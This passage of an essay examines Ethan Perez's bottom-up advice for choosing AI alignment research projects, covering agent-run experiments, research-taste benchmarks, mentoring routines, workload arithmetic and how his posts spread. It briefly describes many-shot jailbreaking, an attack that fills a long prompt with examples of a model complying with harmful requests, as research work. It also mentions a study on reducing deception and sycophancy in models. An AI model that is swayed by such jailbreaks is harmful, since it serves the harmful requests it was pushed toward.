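When Perez sees people doing a task by hand, his instinct now is to ask them to try it with a language model. Since the interview, the tasks a model can try have come to include research itself, because AI agents can write the code for an experiment, run it and report the result. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), used to run a rough first test himself or ask a student to do it. Now he gives the question to an agent, Claude Code, and gets a first answer with almost no human effort and "a few days of GPU time".

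A few days of computing is still a longer wait for results than Perez likes. The upfront time needed to write code has fallen the most, so a project that once took a month to build may no longer need a warning. The order of steps may also matter less. If an agent cut step B from 20 days to 2, starting with A would take 2 days on average and starting with B would take 2.9. Starting with A would then save less than a day, down from almost ten.

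Agents have also become good at deciding which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended AI development tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. (Sherburn also wrote the eleven heuristics.) The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip and 120 hours overall. The 24 human experts, at least two per task, had the same limits and coding model but no AI help in designing experiments.

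For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt as the baseline and measured how much computing a model needed to reach the same score. A model that needed half as much as the baseline would get a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human one. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has risen more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

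The models' remaining weaknesses are relevant to Perez's method. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run and seldom abandoned an idea halfway unless the code had broken. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for submissions with a component that didn't exist in the literature. They found none among 540 model submissions or among the human ones, so the tasks may not call for such inventions.

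Every task also had a clear score, which many alignment questions lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also set the tasks themselves, so they tested only the choice of experiments within a project. They note that they did not measure another part of research taste, picking problems worth solving.

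The same limit applies to a comparison closer to alignment, where people had also already decided which failures to work on. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and it outscored 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours to devise methods. Claude could try repeatedly, and made more than 150 attempts on deception in one small model, whereas the humans couldn't revise their submissions. Anthropic therefore treats the result more as evidence that Claude can find promising methods for people to refine than as a contest.

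Judging proposals is closer to choosing a project, and models are worse at it. Baig and colleagues built a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did about as well as guessing. Models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. On pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%, so the gap may not last. For now, a researcher with an agent can test far more ideas in a week than Perez could in 2024, but still needs people to tell them which results would matter.

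## What the advice asks of junior researchers, and how far it spread

A mentor usually judges which results would matter for a newcomer. Balesni asked Perez whether he had any habits in choosing projects that he wouldn't recommend to others, and Perez named the bottom-up approach. He thinks its pure form will probably work less well for junior researchers, unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks that the one they picked is well motivated.

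This is in slight tension with his closing message, that more junior researchers should stop reading and try something. The two are compatible if the mentor chooses the subject and the newcomer starts experimenting on it straight away. He recommends roughly this division of labour in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, where the junior researcher takes the senior one's guidance on the topic and explores within it, for instance by asking which methods look most likely to work. Someone without a mentor gets the same encouragement to experiment but has nobody to tell them after a day that the result wouldn't matter. They can send a two-page plan to strangers, and some will answer, but that is a weaker check than a weekly meeting.

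Sleight asked how bad a project Perez would accept in order to work with an excellent collaborator. Perez didn't set a limit, but said that if you are unsure about a direction and would learn from somebody experienced, joining them seems pretty good. His example was Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher with strong and controversial opinions, whose collaborators came away visibly better informed because they had learned how he thinks. Other people have worked with Perez, disagreed with his way of doing research and left for something they preferred, and he thinks this also helps people form their own views.

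### One project at a time

Perez advises most junior researchers against splitting their time, because every project has a fixed overhead. They have to read the papers, learn the code, attend the meetings and keep track of what their collaborators are doing before they can contribute anything. This work takes newcomers longer because they know less about the field. He guesses that 20 hours a week on a first project produce close to nothing, while 30 hours produce about 10 hours' worth of useful work.

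On the simplest reading of those two numbers, useful work is the hours spent minus 20 for each project:

- 40 hours on one project: 40 − 20 = 20 useful hours.
- 40 hours split equally between two projects: (20 − 20) + (20 − 20) = 0 useful hours.
- 60 hours split equally between two projects: (30 − 20) + (30 − 20) = 20 useful hours.

Somebody with two half-time projects therefore gains as much by dropping one as by working 20 extra hours a week on both. Perez thinks focusing on one project helps even more than this, because the gains grow faster than the hours. At 60 hours or more, he says, a researcher has the whole codebase in mind, can build on earlier experiments, and gets more ideas from talking to other people.

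These numbers are Perez's impression, and he offers no measurements for them. They also imply that a researcher must spend the same fixed time every week. Some of that time does recur, such as meetings and reading new papers, but learning a codebase is mostly a one-time task, which even someone working 20 hours a week would eventually finish. "Close to nothing" is therefore probably too pessimistic for a part-time researcher who stays with one project for a year, though it is more plausible for a fellow who has twelve weeks.

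The time needed to start making progress also depends on the researcher. Perez ran his model-written evaluations project on about 20% of his time, or one day a week, and by the estimate for newcomers he should have got nothing out of it. But he already knew the field, and Surge's workers were writing the questions. Language models can also reduce the time needed. *ML Safety Research Advice*, which Gabriel Mukobi posted in July 2024 under the name gabem, describes a friend who hadn't studied computer science but got into MATS in 2023 on the strength of good ideas about AI risk. The friend had GPT-4 write most of the code and did very well. That is one anecdote, but coding agents have improved enormously since GPT-4, so a newcomer today can probably start contributing well before the twentieth hour. Agents help less with meetings or with understanding why the project exists.

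A newcomer with one project can still learn about alternatives by talking to people. Perez relied on this early on, when he was still learning to code and each experiment took him more effort. A new model can also make an old idea easy enough to try that it is worth a week's break from the current project. Perez gives AI safety via debate as an example.

### Sixty-hour weeks and burnout

Perez makes 60-hour weeks sound productive, though he doesn't tell anyone to work them. In the *Tips* he writes that hard work helps a lot in this kind of research, because there are usually many reasonable ideas to try and nobody knows which will work. The first success may be the fifth idea or the twentieth. People who run more experiments also get better at picking them, and they stay motivated because something is usually working.

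Right after this, he warns that many researchers burn out or develop an aversion to their work. He counts productive hours, which in his field mostly means coding and running experiments, and thinks it is often easier to make existing hours more productive than to add new ones. He increased his own hours over months or years, and only when it felt comfortable. He also tells collaborators to rest aggressively when ill, especially with COVID, and says most people he works with don't rest enough.

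A fellow in a twelve-week programme can't follow both pieces of advice, because there is no time to build up over years and an application for an extension may depend on what they produce by week twelve. The arithmetic above suggests they should first drop any second project, which they can do without losing sleep. In deciding whether to then work longer hours, they have only Perez's impression that the extra hours bring more than proportional benefits, and his equally informal warning about burnout.

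### What Perez looks for in a collaborator

Perez's mentoring follows the same division of labour. The *Tips* include rough weights for the qualities he looks for in people he works with:

- 45% for implementation speed. At the top of this scale, he and a collaborator agree on an idea one day and the collaborator tells him the next day whether it worked.
- 25% for getting things to work, including finding out why something doesn't.
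- 10% for day-to-day direction, such as choosing the next experiment well.
- 10% for high-level direction, which means working out which research questions are important.
- 5% for communicating clearly.
- 5% for everything else, such as being a good teammate.

The first two items make up the 70% that Perez gives to getting ideas to work quickly. Choosing a project, the subject of the interview, belongs mostly to the fourth item. He puts even more weight on execution for people on their first project, because he often sets the direction himself. The weights are for highly experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability, and he says they vary with a person's role.

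Wentworth thinks the field selects for people who get quick results, and he would presumably see this list as one way it does so. A mentor who gives speed more than four times the weight of judgement about what matters will tend to produce fast researchers who get their topics from someone else. Perez thinks most people can get good at these skills with 6 to 18 months of practice, and he was himself slow at implementing ideas about six months into his research. But a fellowship ends long before 18 months, and the fellow then has to choose a topic with very little practice at choosing one. The list also dates from February 2024, and agents now do much of the implementation. For a human collaborator today, a 45% weight on implementation speed is probably too high, and 10% for knowing which questions matter is too low.

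Perez's default rules for external projects make up for some of this. He asks for an update after almost every full day of work, covering what the person did, what they plan to do next, and any obstacles or worries. At the weekly meeting he wants slides with concrete results and a prioritized list of next steps, because other people find it easier to rank such a list than to come up with one. He also asks for a one-to-one conversation every four weeks, even if there is nothing to discuss. More experienced collaborators, such as those with two first-author papers, can work more independently.

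Perez warns that he may take up to a week to answer a message, but skimming the updates lets him notice when somebody is spending time on the wrong thing. A mentor can therefore catch a badly chosen direction within days. Proposing next steps also gives newcomers practice in making small choices that can be corrected quickly. One of his Astra fellows commented under the post that Perez's collaborators in both programmes had underestimated how much it helps to overcommunicate with him, and that they routinely booked too few meetings. The fellow had also used GPT-4 to turn the post into flashcards.

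### From mentee to handbook

The clearest trace of Perez's habits is *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, which he and John Hughes published in January 2025. Hughes, who wrote most of it, was Perez's MATS mentee in the summer of 2023 and kept working with him as an independent researcher. The text starts from the 70% weighting and explains, for readers including people just starting MATS, which tools help a researcher work that fast. It came with two code repositories that Perez's MATS scholars use.

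Hughes and Perez distinguish "de-risk mode" from "extended project mode." In the first, a researcher answers the most pressing question in a quick notebook, without tidy code or much documentation. In the second, the researcher moves to tested and reviewed code, because by then several people depend on it and a bug could mean repeating expensive runs. Perez does about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. He cites many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The project began as a notebook of about 50 lines.

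Daily updates appear again in the post, this time as the practice of a whole cohort, often with a short daily meeting as well. The post also emphasizes planning more than the interview did, with advice to write down the motivation and goals, list every experiment you can think of, and get feedback from peers. So at least one mentee adopted the method and helped turn it into a handbook for later mentees. The post has no data on whether the method improved their research.

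### Who recommends the interview

LessWrong lists four later posts that link to the interview: Mukobi's guide, an evaluations reading list by Apollo Research (October 2024), *How to Do a PhD (in AI Safety)* (January 2025) and a reading list for generalists (June 2026). All four also link to the *Tips*, so none of them shows that the interview reached readers independently of the *Tips*.

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* has about three times as many as the interview. Besides those four, its list includes a MATS curriculum, the announcement of a new research organisation, and three calls for applicants (April 2025, September 2025 and March 2026) from LASR Labs, another research fellowship. The two posts appeared six weeks apart, so the interview's later date can't explain the difference. On the AI Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* page, which collects posts on the intuition behind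 good research, the *Tips* have 88 points from readers' votes and the interview has 14.

In *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists 67 resources that its advisers recommend most often. The list includes the *Tips* and the post by Hughes and Perez but not the interview. A reader could still reach the interview through Mukobi's guide, which is also listed.

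This is because almost anyone who runs experiments on language models can use a list of methods and meeting rules, even people who think Perez chooses the wrong projects. But his advice on choosing projects divides readers, particularly on the forum where he concedes it is controversial.

Apollo Research's *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* puts the *Tips* under "Core", noting that they align well with Apollo's own approach, and the interview under "Other". Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote most of the list, likes the interview's direction but thinks it undervalues theoretical insight and "thinking for a day before running an experiment", which can reveal that some experiments are unnecessary.

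The strength of that objection depends on the experiment. A day's thought is worthwhile before a week of training runs, but not before sending ten messages to a chatbot, which takes minutes and may show that the thinking was about the wrong thing. Perez would probably agree about the training runs, since he is wary of slow experiments, and the later instruction to list every possible experiment partly agrees with Hobbhahn. They seem to disagree more about reading. Apollo Research introduces the list by saying that papers have saved its team many months of work, whereas Perez calls reading papers "generally not very important" compared with running experiments, though he makes exceptions for new projects and well-studied areas.

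Apollo's list isn't independent evidence, though, because its contributors include Balesni, one of the two interviewers, and Jérémy Scheurer, first author of the 2022 paper on language feedback, the project that Perez describes as starting with a day or two of quick tests. The list is better evidence about one of Perez's projects than about his advice. One of its favourite papers came out of his weekend of model-written evaluations, which produced 154 sets of test questions. Apollo considers the idea highly influential but complains that the data isn't very good and that the methods section is needlessly confusing. The idea's influence is some evidence against the commenter who expected Perez's way of choosing projects to have almost no effect, although another group might have had the same idea a few months later.

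*A reading list for generalists* comes closest to a personal testimonial. Its compiler chose the 18 texts that had helped them most, and listed the interview under "Strategy" without comment. The same group includes a reply by the researcher Richard Ngo, which the compiler recommends because it defends "forward-chainy approaches" against the charge that their individual justifications keep failing. The compiler seems to have taken the bottom-up half of Perez's advice. They list the *Tips* under "Project leadership" because they think the post is a great guide to working well under a manager in any field, and they praise the parts on making work easy for others to follow and on planning realistic timelines.

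Mukobi's guide has much in common with Perez's advice. Mukobi writes that empirical machine learning now depends less on principled understanding than on testing many ideas quickly, and passes on a recommendation to lead only one or two projects at a time. But the guide also tells readers to design experiments around pointed questions instead of running them just because they can, and it suggests learning about the possible dangers of AI first, since this helps people select useful projects. For quick testing, it refers readers to Steinhardt's essay and *Touch reality as soon as possible*, which both predate the interview. Mukobi could have written nearly all of this without Perez, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Perez influenced the guide.

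A university course may also use the interview. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week introductory reading group run by MIT AI Alignment, includes "Bottom-Up Alignment Research (Perez, 2024)" among the recommended readings for its closing session, *Research & Careers in Safety*. This is probably the interview under a descriptive name, since Perez recommends "the bottom up research approach" in his last answer, but the title doesn't match. The reading is optional, and the course sets no work outside its weekly meetings. Participants are supposed to leave the session able to design fast experimental loops, but they could learn this equally well from Steinhardt, who is on the same list.

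### What careers can show

The links show that some people thought the text worth sharing, but not how many readers followed them or whether anyone chose a different project as a result. It would be more useful to know what happened to the researchers who worked under Perez or in programmes he and Sleight helped run.

The Astra Fellowship, for example, reports that over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Sleight was in that cohort and Perez was one of the mentors. But some of those fellows already wanted such a job and would have got one anyway. The fellowship also gave them money, an office full of safety researchers, and mentors who could recommend them to employers, so even a perfect estimate of its effect wouldn't isolate the effect of Perez's advice on choosing projects.

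Results from MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program, which Sleight later managed, would have the same problem. MATS has many mentors, and they disagree about this question. Wentworth, for example, also taught there and started his scholars at a whiteboard.

A fairer test would assign the advice at random. Among fellows with the same mentor, half could run an experiment in their first week and half could spend the first month reading. Outside researchers could then score the finished projects without knowing which group each came from. Twenty fellows would be far too few, because if seven of ten early experimenters and five of ten readers did good work, luck could easily explain the difference. The scores would also be unreliable, since the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time.
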